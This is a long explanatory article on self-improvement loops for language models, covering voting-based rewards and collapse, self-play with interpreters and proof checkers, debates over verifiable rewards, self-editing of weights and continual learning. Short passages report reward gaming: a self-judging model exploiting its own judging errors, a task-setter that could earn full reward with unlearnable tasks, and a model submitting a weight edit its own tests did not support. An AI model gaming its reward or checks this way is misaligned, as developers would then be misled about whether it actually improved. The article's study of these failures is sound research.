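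The effect of exploration depends on its strength, c, and the number of possible answers, n. If c is below 1/n, the model almost always commits to one answer. If c is above n/(4(n − 1)), all the answers end up equally probable. Between these values, the outcome depends on the starting probabilities. For ten answers, the boundaries are 0.10 and about 0.28. If the leading answer starts at 20% and the others split the rest equally, c must exceed 0.18 to stop it from taking over. If it starts at 40%, c must exceed 0.27, so collapse is easiest to prevent early in training.

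Another option is to add a bonus for rare answers, equal to a coefficient b times the negative logarithm of the answer's share of the group. Suppose a nearly collapsed model makes G attempts and all but one agree. Each agreeing attempt receives 1 + b·log(G/(G − 1)), and the odd one receives b·log G. The odd one receives more only if b exceeds 1/log(G − 1), which is 0.51 for groups of 8 and 0.24 for groups of 64. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, divides the rewards by their standard deviation within each group. A bonus added after this division must be roughly two to three times as large.

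Hwang and Hwang tested the bonus on 128 MATH-500 problems. The model initially favoured a wrong answer on half of them. After 200 training updates with ordinary voting, the model was stuck on one answer for 66–79% of the problems on which it had initially been undecided. A bonus of 0.6, added before the division, cut this to less than 2%. The model then solved 71.0% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 56.1% without the bonus. But it solved only 36.5% in a single attempt, compared with 48.1% without the bonus and 35.4% before training.

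In another test, a separate reward model chose the best of 32 solutions from each model. The untrained model scored highest, at 60.3%, followed by the model trained with the bonus at 56.9% and the one trained without it at 52.6%. Training on agreement had therefore made this model less useful to a developer with a good outside judge.

Hwang and Hwang prove that, on any single question, exploration that treats all answers alike can't make the right answer overtake a more probable wrong one. Suppose the right answer starts at 35% and a wrong one at 40%. Probabilities change continuously in their model, so the right answer would have to draw level before overtaking. But two answers with equal probabilities receive equal changes, and running the equations backwards from that point shows that they must always have been level, which contradicts their different starting points. This result can fail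 when questions share weights. In a test with multiple-choice questions, the model settled on one letter for some questions and later switched to another, though nothing guarantees that such a switch is towards the right answer.

### Checking the work instead of counting votes

Training can reliably correct a wrong answer that the model favours only if the score treats right and wrong answers differently. A model may be able to supply such a score by examining the content of its answers. He et al. tried this with Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. If the numbers are 3, 8 and 26 and the target is 50, one solution is 3 × 8 + 26. They had the model write solutions, prompted it again to judge whether each was correct, and used its judgments as the reward.

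Around update 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model began to exploit its own mistakes as a judge. They then recovered and stayed right more than half the time, while true accuracy kept rising. The method did much better than a confidence reward. An instruction-tuned version of the model started above 60% and finished above 80%. The base version succeeded with one wording of the checking prompt but failed with another.

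He and colleagues class this reward as external too, but the result is better evidence that a closed loop can last longer if the model checks its work than if it counts votes among its answers. However, the check was simple arithmetic, and the models had at most four billion parameters.

On vaguer tasks, such as deciding whether a reply is concise enough, a judge's standards can drift. Li and colleagues retrained a judge on its own verdicts, and it came to reject nearly everything. They describe this briefly and give no figures, so their account shows that such drift can happen but not how fast or how often. Voting fails in the opposite direction, by giving every attempt full marks. In both cases every attempt gets the same score, so the training signal disappears.

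Training a separate verifier on the majority's answers doesn't solve the problem either, because the verifier can learn the majority's errors and pass them back to the model, as *TRUER* (2026) points out. The paper proposes a reward corrector that stays frozen while the model trains on new problems. This keeps the corrector from drifting, but it must first learn elsewhere to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

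### Collapse with an external grader

Accuracy can rise and then fall even when the reward comes from outside the model. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen models on competitive-programming tasks, with a reward from a program that graded their code. In one long run, a model with seven billion weights went from solving 25% of tasks in a single attempt to solving 81% after 50 updates, but its success rate was close to zero by update 200.

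Lin also chained ten runs of 20 updates, each starting from the model the previous run produced. The final models solved 11.8% of the tasks on average. This rose to 22.2% when Lin passed on the best version from each run and stopped the next run shortly after the point where the previous one had peaked. Switching to GRPO without these precautions gave 20.7%, but accuracy still dropped by about 17 points between the peak and the end of a typical run. Lin thinks continued training narrows the model's behaviour around brittle patterns that happened to earn rewards.

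Some of the collapse under intrinsic rewards may therefore come from the training algorithm, but not all of it can. Shafayat and colleagues found that rewards based on true answers kept improving the same model on the same problems past the point where rewards based on voting had begun to ruin it.

The two failures also look different to a developer watching the reward. In Lin's runs, the reward fell along with the model's ability, so a developer could stop training and return to an earlier version. A voting reward instead rises to its maximum as the model fails. A sudden jump in the reward may be a warning, but it happens at the same time as the damage. Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training. Those answers are an external signal, even though the model never trains on them.

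## Self-set tasks scored by rules, code and proof checkers

A model can write all its own training data and still improve a great deal if something it cannot alter scores every attempt. The clearest example comes from board games, where the rules decide who has won. Language models that set their own problems can use a code interpreter or a proof checker to score their attempts, but they tend to run out of useful problems.

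### How AlphaZero learned chess

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by self-play, meaning that it played against itself. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) started each network with random weights and gave it no human games. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and a value v, which estimates the final result from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win).

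Before each move, a search explores possible continuations. It favours moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has not yet tried often. Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The search finds that A loses the queen three moves later, so out of 800 trials it spends 80 on A, 680 on B and 40 on C. The program then usually plays B, and the shares of 10%, 85% and 5% become a training target for the network. The search plays better than the network alone, and training teaches the network to pick immediately the move that the search needed hundreds of trials to find.

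When the game ends, the rules supply the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. For each position, training reduces

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

where π stands for the search's shares and p for the network's move probabilities. There is also a small penalty for large weights. The first term pulls the predicted result towards the actual one, and the second pulls the network's choice of moves towards the search's. The updated network then guides the search in the next games. DeepMind (2017) described the same cycle in AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that played only Go. Each round improved the program slightly, which raised the quality of the games it learned from next.

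AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, though it used 5,000 specialised chips to generate its training games. In a 100-game match, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

The search could not have produced this skill without the rules, because most of the values it compares come from the same network. If the network gave high values to positions where it had lost its queen, the search would favour moves that lose it. The rules correct such errors because they determine the result of every finished game. Even random play sometimes ends in checkmate, so the network can first learn accurate values for positions just before the end. The search can then steer towards those positions from a few moves earlier, and accurate values spread back towards the opening. The rules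 of chess fit on a few pages, and almost everything AlphaZero learned follows from them, but working it out took an enormous amount of computation.

### A Python interpreter as judge

A language model solving problems has no opponent, so researchers have it play two roles, setting tasks and solving them. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this with short Python programs. Each task involves a program, an input and an output. For example, the program might add up the even numbers in a list, so the input [3, 4, 7, 10] gives 14. The solver may have to predict the output, write the program from several examples, or find any input that produces 14, such as [14].

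The task-setter writes the program and the input, but Python computes the output. The system runs the program twice and keeps the task only if the program finishes without an error and gives the same output both times, so a mistake by the task-setter can't introduce a wrong answer. Training began from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

The solver earns a point for a correct answer. The task-setter earns 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, but it earns nothing if all of them succeed or all fail. If the solver makes eight attempts and each succeeds with probability p, the task-setter's expected reward is

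(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸.

The reward is highest when p, the solver's success rate on a task, is about 26%. As the solver improves, tasks at that level become easier for it, so the task-setter has to find harder ones.

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on programming and mathematics problems that people had written. The table gives average scores before and after training.

| Starting model | Programming | Mathematics |
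|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion weights | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |

The largest gains were in mathematics, although the models had practised only on code. This suggests that much of the training's effect was to bring out skills the models had already learned in pretraining. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 model with seven billion weights rose from an overall average of 39.8 to 46.8, while its developer's instruction-trained version scored 46.7. Self-play had therefore brought the model to roughly the level of ordinary post-training without using any problems written by people.

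When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and not the task-setting role, they still got most of the improvement, with an average score of 45.4.

### The same game with a majority vote

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the interpreter with a majority vote over the model's own answers. It starts with two copies of one model. One copy writes mathematics questions, and the other, the solver, answers each question ten times. The solver is then trained with its most common answer as the label.

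The task-setter's reward for a question is 1 − 2|a − ½|, where a is the share of answers that match the label, minus a penalty if the question resembles others in the batch. Before the penalty, the reward is 1 if five of ten answers match, 0.4 if eight match and 0 if all ten match. Each round, the system starts with 8,000 candidate questions and keeps those for which three to seven of the ten answers match.

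R-Zero worked well over a short run, raising the mathematics average of a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 42.6 to 49.1 in three rounds. Absolute Zero, which uses an external signal, reached 46.4 in the same comparison. R-Zero had an advantage because it practised on mathematics questions while Absolute Zero practised on code, but the result shows that an external signal does not guarantee faster progress at the start.

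In the fourth round, the R-Zero model's average fell to 46.5. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, had peaked after the first round. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that by the fifth round the four-billion-weight model's average had fallen to 42.9, almost the same as its starting score.

One likely cause is that the labels get worse. Using GPT-4o, Huang and colleagues estimated that the share of correct labels fell from 79% in the first round to 69% in the second and 63% in the third. This decline is hard to avoid because R-Zero gives the highest reward to questions on which the solver's answers are split, and a vote among those answers is least reliable on such questions. A code interpreter doesn't have this problem, since it is as accurate on hard programs as on easy ones.

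*Tempo-Zero* (2026) gives a more direct comparison. The system sets itself questions about videos, and programs determine the correct answers. A majority vote would have given the wrong label to 52.5% of 7,420 questions. The vote's error rate was 48.2% with the larger of the two trained models and 56.8% with the smaller.

### Checking the question as well as the answer

In Absolute Zero, Python both rejects faulty tasks and scores the answers. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated these roles in *Survive or Collapse*. They trained a Qwen3 model with four billion weights to predict the output of programs it had written. In some runs they admitted only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice, while in others they admitted every program the system could read. Accuracy was 14% at the start of training, and the table shows accuracy at the end.

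| Source of the rewards | Only working programs admitted | All programs admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Python's output | 71% | 0.2% |
| The model's own answers | 67% | 0.7% |

Without the filter, training failed even when the scoring was correct. The task-setter began writing programs whose output changed from run to run, such as ones that print a set of words in varying order. With the filter, the model did nearly as well when it was rewarded for agreeing with itself as when Python supplied the answers. Pu and colleagues conclude that stability depends on which tasks enter training, and that no reward is sufficient without a strict filter.

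The conclusion is too broad. A second experiment used a tiny arithmetic language in which an expression can have only one result. Without the filter, models scored on the correct results did not collapse, but they didn't improve reliably either. The claim that a filter is enough is also hard to reconcile with the experiments of Shafayat and colleagues, who trained on human-written competition problems and found that majority voting still ruined the model. Predicting the output of a short program may be a task on which the most common answer is usually right.

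The filter also had to be strict. When it let through 5% of the faulty programs, the model's agreement with itself began to exceed its accuracy on the training tasks, but its test accuracy hardly changed. Test accuracy was still 65% when the filter let through 20% of the faulty programs, but it was 0.4% when the filter let through 40%, so a developer who watched only the test scores would have had little warning.

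### How the supply of useful tasks runs out

A perfect filter does not keep the model improving. With the filter fully closed, Pu and colleagues saw fast learning for about 160 updates, slower learning from stored tasks until about update 440, and then almost none. By the end, fewer than 1% of the task-setter's proposals entered the training pool. Most of the others were rejected because they did not match the solver's level.

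*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that a sufficiently capable task-setter can earn the best possible reward while the solver learns nothing useful. For instance, the task-setter could write a program that scrambles a number through hundreds of multiplications and reports only whether the result is odd. Python can check the answer perfectly, but the solver can't follow the calculation and guesses correctly half the time. The task therefore looks suitably difficult however often the task-setter repeats it with new numbers. Chess avoids this problem because a player can win only by finding moves that the opponent fails to answer.

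Variety can shrink for other reasons too. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) measured the entropy of models during Absolute Zero training and found that it fell steadily. It fell more slowly when the researchers stopped training the task-setting role. They suggest that training both roles doubles the pressure towards a narrow range of outputs, because one network plays both.

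Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) propose in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that such loops stall when the amount of structure the model can learn stops increasing from round to round. They estimated this amount, called epiplexity, during self-play on Absolute Zero's three kinds of task, and it fluctuated between rounds without growing steadily. In a separate test, tasks that required a whole program contained much more epiplexity than tasks that required an input or an output. For the same data, epiplexity rose with solver size up to a point and then fell, perhaps because larger solvers could memorise the examples.

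Liu and colleagues propose three remedies: improving the task-setter and judge at the same pace as the solver, increasing the model's size or thinking time as the tasks get harder, and having the system look for outside material. They tested none of these in a long run, and with the third the system would no longer be self-contained.

In the longer experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the same four-billion-weight Qwen3 model for 15 rounds with six methods, including Absolute Zero, R-Zero and R-Diverse. With every method, accuracy rose, levelled off and then declined, although R-Diverse had still been improving after five rounds in its developers' own tests. Absolute Zero's external checker did not prevent the decline, even though it was as accurate in the last round as in the first.

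To detect the problem early, Wang and colleagues train a small language model on one round's questions and answers, then measure how well it predicts the next round's. Their "learnable information gain" is the average prediction penalty on the new text minus the penalty on the old. A gain near zero suggests that the new round mostly repeats the old one. In the R-Zero run, the gain reached zero in round three and accuracy peaked in round four. Across the six methods, the warning came one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two consecutive low readings gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% without the rule. The rule can be applied without knowing the correct answers.

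The measure works as an alarm, but the name promises too much. If the small model fits the old round perfectly, the gain equals

KL(new‖old) + H(new) − H(old).

Random text would have high entropy and so a large gain, although it contains nothing to learn. A round of new text could score zero if its lower entropy cancelled out the difference. The measure also doesn't account for whether the answers are right.

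Outside problems helped once the model stopped improving. Wang and colleagues chose problems that resembled the model's mistakes and that it had not already learned, which raised their method's average mathematics score from 53.6 to 55.7.

### Whether checked rewards create ability or surface it

If self-play mainly brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining, its improvement should plateau. Whether training adds new abilities or mainly brings out existing ones is a question for all training with verifiable rewards, and researchers have debated it mostly in terms of pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

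*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models usually solved more problems when given dozens or hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made the models more likely to use solutions they could already produce, and had narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

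A made-up example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 problems with probability 50% per attempt, another 40 with probability 2%, and the rest never. Training raises the success rate per attempt to 95% on the first 40 and to 60% on half of the second 40, but the model can no longer solve the other 20 in that second group. Pass@1 rises from about 21% to 50%, while pass@256 falls from about 80% to 60%.

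In reply, Nvidia researchers argued in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier training runs had been too short and too narrow. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 updates on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They penalised the model for straying from a reference version, which they periodically reset. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the starting model had failed in every attempt, and the gains were largest where the starting model was weak. On some mathematics tests, though, pass@k with many attempts stayed flat or fell, as Yue and colleagues had found.

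These results are compatible if the outcome depends on how much the model has already learned about the task. A model trained on millions of mathematics solutions has partly learned many methods that further training can improve, but it has more to learn when a puzzle is unfamiliar.

As with the knights and knaves puzzles, pass@k is a poor measure of ability when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses per problem would solve about 23% of the problems. A language model also gives every text at least a tiny probability, so with enough attempts it would write any proof that fits within its length limit. A model that gets each step of a ten-step solution right 25% of the time can already produce the solution, but only about once in a million attempts, which is too rare to be useful. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it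 will succeed about 35% of the time.

The best argument for self-set tasks is that a checker gives no useful feedback on a problem the model never solves, but a good task-setter can supply shorter problems between those the model can solve and those it can't. Too much training can still destroy the skill it has built. By the last round of Wang and colleagues' 15-round R-Zero run, the model was less reliable and less varied than at its peak. Its pass@8 had fallen from 75.4% to 55.6%, and the average number of different correct solutions in eight attempts had fallen from 2.6 to 1.4.

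### Proofs and constructions

AI systems have solved major open problems in mathematics. Two earlier Google DeepMind systems are useful examples because their developers described in detail what people, models and checkers each did.

AlphaProof (2024) combined a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's training method and used the proof checker Lean to check its proofs. Its practice problems came mostly from human mathematics, which another model had translated into Lean's formal language. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems after people had translated the questions by hand. When it couldn't yet solve a problem, it generated variations of the question as intermediate tasks, tried to prove those, and trained on the successful proofs until it could solve the original. This took up to three days.

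FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues presented in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), made progress on an open problem. The problem is to find the most points one can choose from a grid, with three positions in each direction, without any three lying on a line (where lines may wrap around the edges). In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, and the largest known set had 496. FunSearch found one with 512. A computer can check this set in well under a second, because each pair of points determines the only third point that could complete a line, and there are only 130,816 pairs.

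The language model in FunSearch received no further training. It wrote short programs for building cap sets, which are sets of points with no three in a line. Another program ran and scored them, and the system gave the best ones back to the model as starting points for new attempts. People chose the problem, wrote the scoring program and supplied the outline that the model's code filled in. Most of the roughly one million attempts were useless, but the scoring program could reliably filter them out.

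Lean offers a similar guarantee that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement means what people intended. For example, Lean evaluates 2 - 3 as 0 when both are natural numbers, so a careless translation into Lean can turn a hard question into a trivial one. Lean also accepts a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 as readily as a proof of a famous conjecture, so a person or another part of the system has to decide what is worth proving.

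### How much of knowledge has a checker

Few subjects have a judge as good as the rules of chess.

| Question | What settles it | Typical wait | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who won this chess game? | The rules | None | Nothing |
| Is this formal proof valid? | A proof checker | Seconds or minutes | Whether the statement is the intended one |
| Does this program work? | A test suite | Seconds to hours | Cases nobody thought to test |
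| Does this molecule bind to this protein? | A laboratory measurement | Days or weeks | What it does in a living body |
| Does this drug prolong life? | A clinical trial | Years | Rare side effects |
| Was this law fair? | No agreed test | | |

A checker's speed matters as much as its accuracy. AlphaZero trained on 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, or about 2.9 billion positions counting repeats, whereas a five-year clinical trial may provide a single answer. Simulations can supply some of the missing answers, but a model trained against a simulation also learns the simulation's errors, which only further measurements can reveal.

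In their survey of training beyond human supervision, Yang and colleagues point out that creative writing, open-ended questions and complicated work for users can have several good outcomes. The best one may depend on context, taste or consequences that appear much later. A learned judge for such tasks has the same weaknesses as a reward model.

Practice in checkable subjects may still help elsewhere. Absolute Zero's training on code improved performance in mathematics, and in Huang and colleagues' comparison it raised a Qwen3 model's average on three broad reasoning tests from 26.3 to 29.3. But those tests also consist of questions with known answers, so they don't measure whether practice on programs makes a model better at judging a historical argument or the fairness of a law, and it is hard to design a test that would.

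## Which of these limits depend on current architectures

Nearly all the language models in these experiments are transformers, networks that do a fixed amount of computation for each token. Developers also freeze the weights before release, so the models stop learning once people start to use them. A different kind of network, or one that kept learning, might avoid some of the failures described so far. Other limits would apply to any learner, because they depend on the information available to it.

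### What each limit assumes

| Limit | When it applies | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| No new facts about the world | Nothing reaches the learner from outside | New input |
| Rare content disappears | Each generation learns only from a finite sample of the last one's output | Keeping or adding real data |
| Self-imitation has no direction | The only goal is to reproduce the previous model | Another goal, which may be a bad one |
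| Variety disappears quickly | The network or its sampling settings favour common outputs | A different design or different settings |
| A lost ability never returns | Nobody kept the data or weights that contained it | Storage |
| The model misjudges its answers | The judge shares the generator's mistakes | Better judgement, up to a point |
| Learning stops at release | Developers freeze the weights | Continued training |

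The limits on new facts, rare content and self-imitation hold for every architecture. The others depend largely on choices that developers make.

Even an ideal learner with unlimited computing power needs observations. Solomonoff induction is a theoretical predictor that considers every program that could have produced the data so far, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. No computer can run it exactly. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) states that if a program of s bits generates the data, the predictions are accurate at most positions once the number of observations is much larger than s/ε², where ε is the acceptable error. For a program of 1,000 bits and an error of 0.1, that means far more than 100,000 observations.

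The limit on rare content may depend partly on architecture. A model that has learned multiplication can work out 17 × 24 even if every example of it has vanished from the training data, but it can't work out a lost telephone number. A better architecture could therefore preserve more of the knowledge that follows from general rules, but arbitrary facts would still be lost unless someone kept a copy.

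### How the network affects the speed of collapse

Gilestro measured how far real networks depart from the exact copying that the Wright-Fisher equations assume. Two sequence-generating networks, one recurrent and one feedforward, collapsed more slowly than the equations predict because they gave some probability to items absent from their training data. An image autoencoder, which compresses images and reconstructs them, concentrated on its most common outputs and collapsed faster.

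The autoencoder started with thirty kinds of handwritten digit (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses). Without real data, it was drawing a single blurred shape within fifteen generations. When about 10% of each generation's images were real, all thirty kinds remained. In Gilestro's simulation, an exact copier needed only about 5% real data to keep 95% of its diversity. Gilestro attributes the difference to the autoencoder's sharpening, although the two tests measured slightly different things.

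The smoothing networks collapsed more slowly, but they also preserved false variants, so counting the surviving items overstated their performance. Sampling settings can matter as much as the network. In the earlier experiments on children's stories, the same small GPT-2 model deteriorated far faster when it generated text at a lower temperature.

### Language models and the ideal predictor

Some researchers argue that training a network to predict the next token makes it approximate Solomonoff induction. If they are right, a large language model might already be close to the best possible learner. Zenil and colleagues tested this on 26 saved versions of open models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. They compared each model's probabilities for the next digit in sequences of 0s, 1s and 2s with those of a predictor that considers 177,591 small programs and favours short ones. A program that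 prints 1 forever takes 3.58 bits to describe and the most complex rules take 20.43, so the predictor initially gives the simple program about 117,000 times as much weight as one of the most complex.

The test relies on a guarantee about such a predictor's total penalty. Suppose 10% of the predictor's initial weight goes to a crude rule that estimates each digit's probability from how often that digit has appeared. The predictor's probability for any sequence is then at least a tenth of the rule's, so its total penalty exceeds the rule's by at most log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits.

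None of the language models stayed within that margin. After 24 digits of each model's worst sequence, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the crude rule, the median model 36.5 bits and the worst 128. For comparison, guessing all 24 digits at random gives a total loss of about 38 bits. Zenil and colleagues followed six of the models for 256 digits. Three levelled off at 7 to 13 bits behind, which is consistent with a weaker guarantee of the same kind, and the other three kept falling behind.

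Larger models came closer to the program-based predictor in one family but moved further from it in another. Most of the first family's trend disappeared when the researchers put a space after each digit, so size had no clear effect in this test. Training models to follow instructions or to reason also changed little.

These results are evidence against the claim that next-token training alone produces a universal learner, but they are much weaker evidence about self-improvement. The models had to give a probability immediately, whereas a current system would probably approach such a puzzle by writing out its reasoning or running code. People would presumably fail the same test, yet they have improved their knowledge a great deal.

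In an exploratory analysis, models from the same family departed from the ideal in more similar ways (a correlation of 0.47) than models from different families (0.29). A judge from the generator's own family may therefore be more likely to share its errors.

### Why building programs is not enough

Zenil and colleagues do not extend their pessimism to systems that build and test programs, because a test can refute a program's predictions. They count two recent frontier systems, Fable and Astra, in this group and no longer regard them as purely statistical. They judge a system by what it does, whatever its architecture, so a transformer that learned to write executable models and revise them after failed predictions would qualify. Adding a symbolic module to a transformer would not be enough if the module only reworded the transformer's own assertions.

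Another of their experiments separates building programs from testing them. They ran a program search for 48 hidden rules, each generating a sequence of zeros and ones. The search started with eight digits and accepted one more in each of 14 cycles. The table shows how the results depended on where the new digits came from.

| Source of each new digit | Accuracy on later digits | Rules identified exactly |
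|---|---|---|
| The selected program's own prediction | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| The true sequence, at a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| The true sequence, where the leading programs were most divided | 100% | 100% |

When the search used its own predictions as evidence, it did little better than chance, even though its programs always fitted every digit it had accepted. It had the symbolic machinery that Zenil and colleagues recommend, but this didn't help without outside digits. Good design did help the search use outside digits more efficiently. Choosing the most informative position cut the average time to identify a rule from 7.25 cycles to 5.04.

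### Models that edit their own weights

In most self-training, an optimisation program written by engineers changes the model's weights, but researchers have begun to give the model more of this job. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) describes SEAL, a 2025 system in which the model writes training data and chooses the training settings, and a fixed procedure then updates its weights. SEAL learns which of these "self-edits" work by testing the updated model on tasks with known answers, rather than relying on the model's own judgement.

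Two papers from November 2026 let a model change its weights directly, without any gradient calculation. A typical edit starts by comparing a layer's activations, the numbers it computes, on problems the model got wrong and problems it got right. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is a direction d. The edit replaces the layer's output matrix W with

W − αddᵀW,

which weakens whatever the layer writes along d by the fraction α. If a layer's output is (3, 4), d is (0, 1) and α is one half, the new output is (3, 2).

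In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) repeated this for five generations with a Qwen model of 27 billion weights. In each generation, the model used its answers to 500 problems to write eight candidate edits. They scored every candidate on 500 hidden problems and kept the best one if it beat the current model. The edited model then wrote the next set of edits.

Accuracy on the hidden problems rose from 73.95% to 76.45%, with successive gains of 1.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 and 0 points. On a separate test not used for selection, it rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, or 29 more correct answers out of 2,000. The smaller gain on the separate test suggests that some of the edits were selected partly by luck. The researchers had also suggested the wrong-versus-right comparison in their prompt, so the model did not have to invent it.

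Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, obtained a larger gain with an earlier Qwen model of the same size. The model's best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 new mathematics problems. Much of the gain seems to have come from fixing one fault, in which the model ran out of space before answering. In one case, the original model repeated a single sentence 549 times. The model withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions. Every session began from the original weights, so the gains did not build on each other.

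Size made a large difference. The two-billion-weight version made no edit. The four-billion version damaged itself and withdrew its edits. The nine-billion version submitted an edit that its own tests did not support, which cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Only the largest version improved. The ability to make useful edits evidently depends on the model, so it may well grow.

Both papers still needed an external signal. The models used graded answers to choose which activations to compare, and a check on problems they could not see helped determine which edits to keep. Without the grades, a model would have to guess which of its answers were wrong. The direction it removed might then distinguish unusual answers from common ones, in which case the edit would have much the same effect as a majority vote.

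### The introspection threshold

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes that a system must pass a threshold before it can improve itself lastingly. The idea comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who noted that machines usually build machines simpler than themselves, but thought that above some critical level of complexity they could build equal or better ones. In his design, a self-reproducing machine contains a description of the whole machine, which it both follows and copies.

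For self-improvement, Zhang and colleagues replace copying with introspection, by which they mean that a program can simulate its own operation. They use a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene. It states that for any computable way f of transforming programs, there is a program e that behaves exactly like f(e). Let f simulate a program for at most T steps, evaluate the result with a function V and rewrite the program with a function M. The theorem then guarantees a program ω that behaves like

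M(V(simulation of ω for T steps)).

When ω runs, it therefore simulates itself, judges what happened and produces a modified version. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that a system can keep modifying itself recursively only if it starts with this structure. They find only "quasi-introspection" in current language models and suggest three reasons: the models can't read all their own weights, each pass through the network has a fixed depth, and what the models report about themselves may only repeat what people have written about AI.

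The experiments with weight editing weaken the first reason. Given suitable software, a model with 27 billion weights could inspect measurements of its own layers and make useful changes to those layers. It received only summaries because the full list of weights would never fit in its prompt, so useful edits evidently don't require access to every weight.

A more serious problem is that the construction takes V as given. A program whose V rewarded agreement among its own answers would have the required structure and could still get steadily worse. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold does not guarantee gains. They also note that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary change to a program is an improvement, which is why they judge only what happens within T steps. They prove that such a program can eventually turn itself into any other program, including worse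 ones.

Self-simulation is also unnecessary for some kinds of improvement. Breeders raised the oil content of maize for a century, although maize plants do not simulate themselves. The conjecture applies only to systems that direct their own changes, and it describes how such a system could make changes but not how it would recognise good ones.

### Continual learning, memory and merging

A model that kept learning after release could take in facts missing from its original training data. The main technical difficulty is that new training tends to overwrite old skills. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) describes a model that reads a stream of texts and stores each one in its weights without rereading earlier ones. The model selects which parts of the network to update, and training rewards it for learning the new text and retaining earlier ones.

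Another remedy is to replay saved examples. In Gilestro's six-generation experiment, each line of models learned one new skill per generation from 300 new examples and 150 old ones. In lines that were not required to merge with others, accuracy on the first skill rose from 85% to 88% while the models learned five more skills.

Both methods address forgetting, and both depend on a supply of outside material. A searchable memory has a similar dependence. An office assistant gains a fact when it records that a supplier rejected an invoice, but if it records its own guess about the reason and later reads that guess as a fact, it has created a small closed loop.

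Merging lets one model gain what another has learned. Gilestro took two copies of an image classifier and trained each on the classes the other lacked. Each forgot the other's classes and scored about 50%, but a network with their averaged weights scored 95.5%. Each model is a source of outside information for the other, but merging gives the pair as a whole no new information about the world, because the data-processing inequality applies to a population of models as it does to one.

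Averaging also fails when the parents contradict each other. In another test, Gilestro trained two classifiers on different labels for the same images. As the share of conflicting classes grew, the merged network's accuracy fell from 97% to 3%. Merging cannot determine which parent is right. A developer can detect disagreements beforehand by giving both parents the same inputs, though resolving them is harder. Gilestro found that frequent disagreement predicted a bad merge better than the distance between the parents' weights did.

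### Tools and experience

Tools supply an external signal when their results depend on something other than the model. A calculator can correct a model's answer from 398 to 408. A search engine can return a measurement, but it can also return a page that the same model wrote earlier. Models can also learn to find useful material. In their survey of self-improvement, Yang and colleagues describe a web crawler that uses a trained scorer to choose which pages to visit. It visited 21% of the pages and achieved more than 95% of the training benefit of an ideal selection. This makes outside information easier to obtain, but the model still needs it.

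David Silver and Richard Sutton go further in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), arguing that agents should learn mainly from long streams of interaction with the world, with rewards based on what happens. A health assistant, for example, could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, whereas today's models learn from a rater's opinion of their advice. This would remove the limit set by what raters can recognise, but it would do so by supplying far more external signal. The measurements would also still be proxies. A drug can lower someone's resting heart rate without making them fitter. Silver and Sutton suggest letting users' feedback adjust the rewards, which brings back human judgement for what instruments don't measure.

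In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton also criticised language models themselves, saying that they learn what a person would say rather than what will happen, and that they have no goal that would make one output right. Patel later replied that imitation gives a model a starting point from which it can learn by trial and error. Sutton's objection fits pretraining and closed loops better than it fits later training on checked answers, where a test suite determines which output is right.

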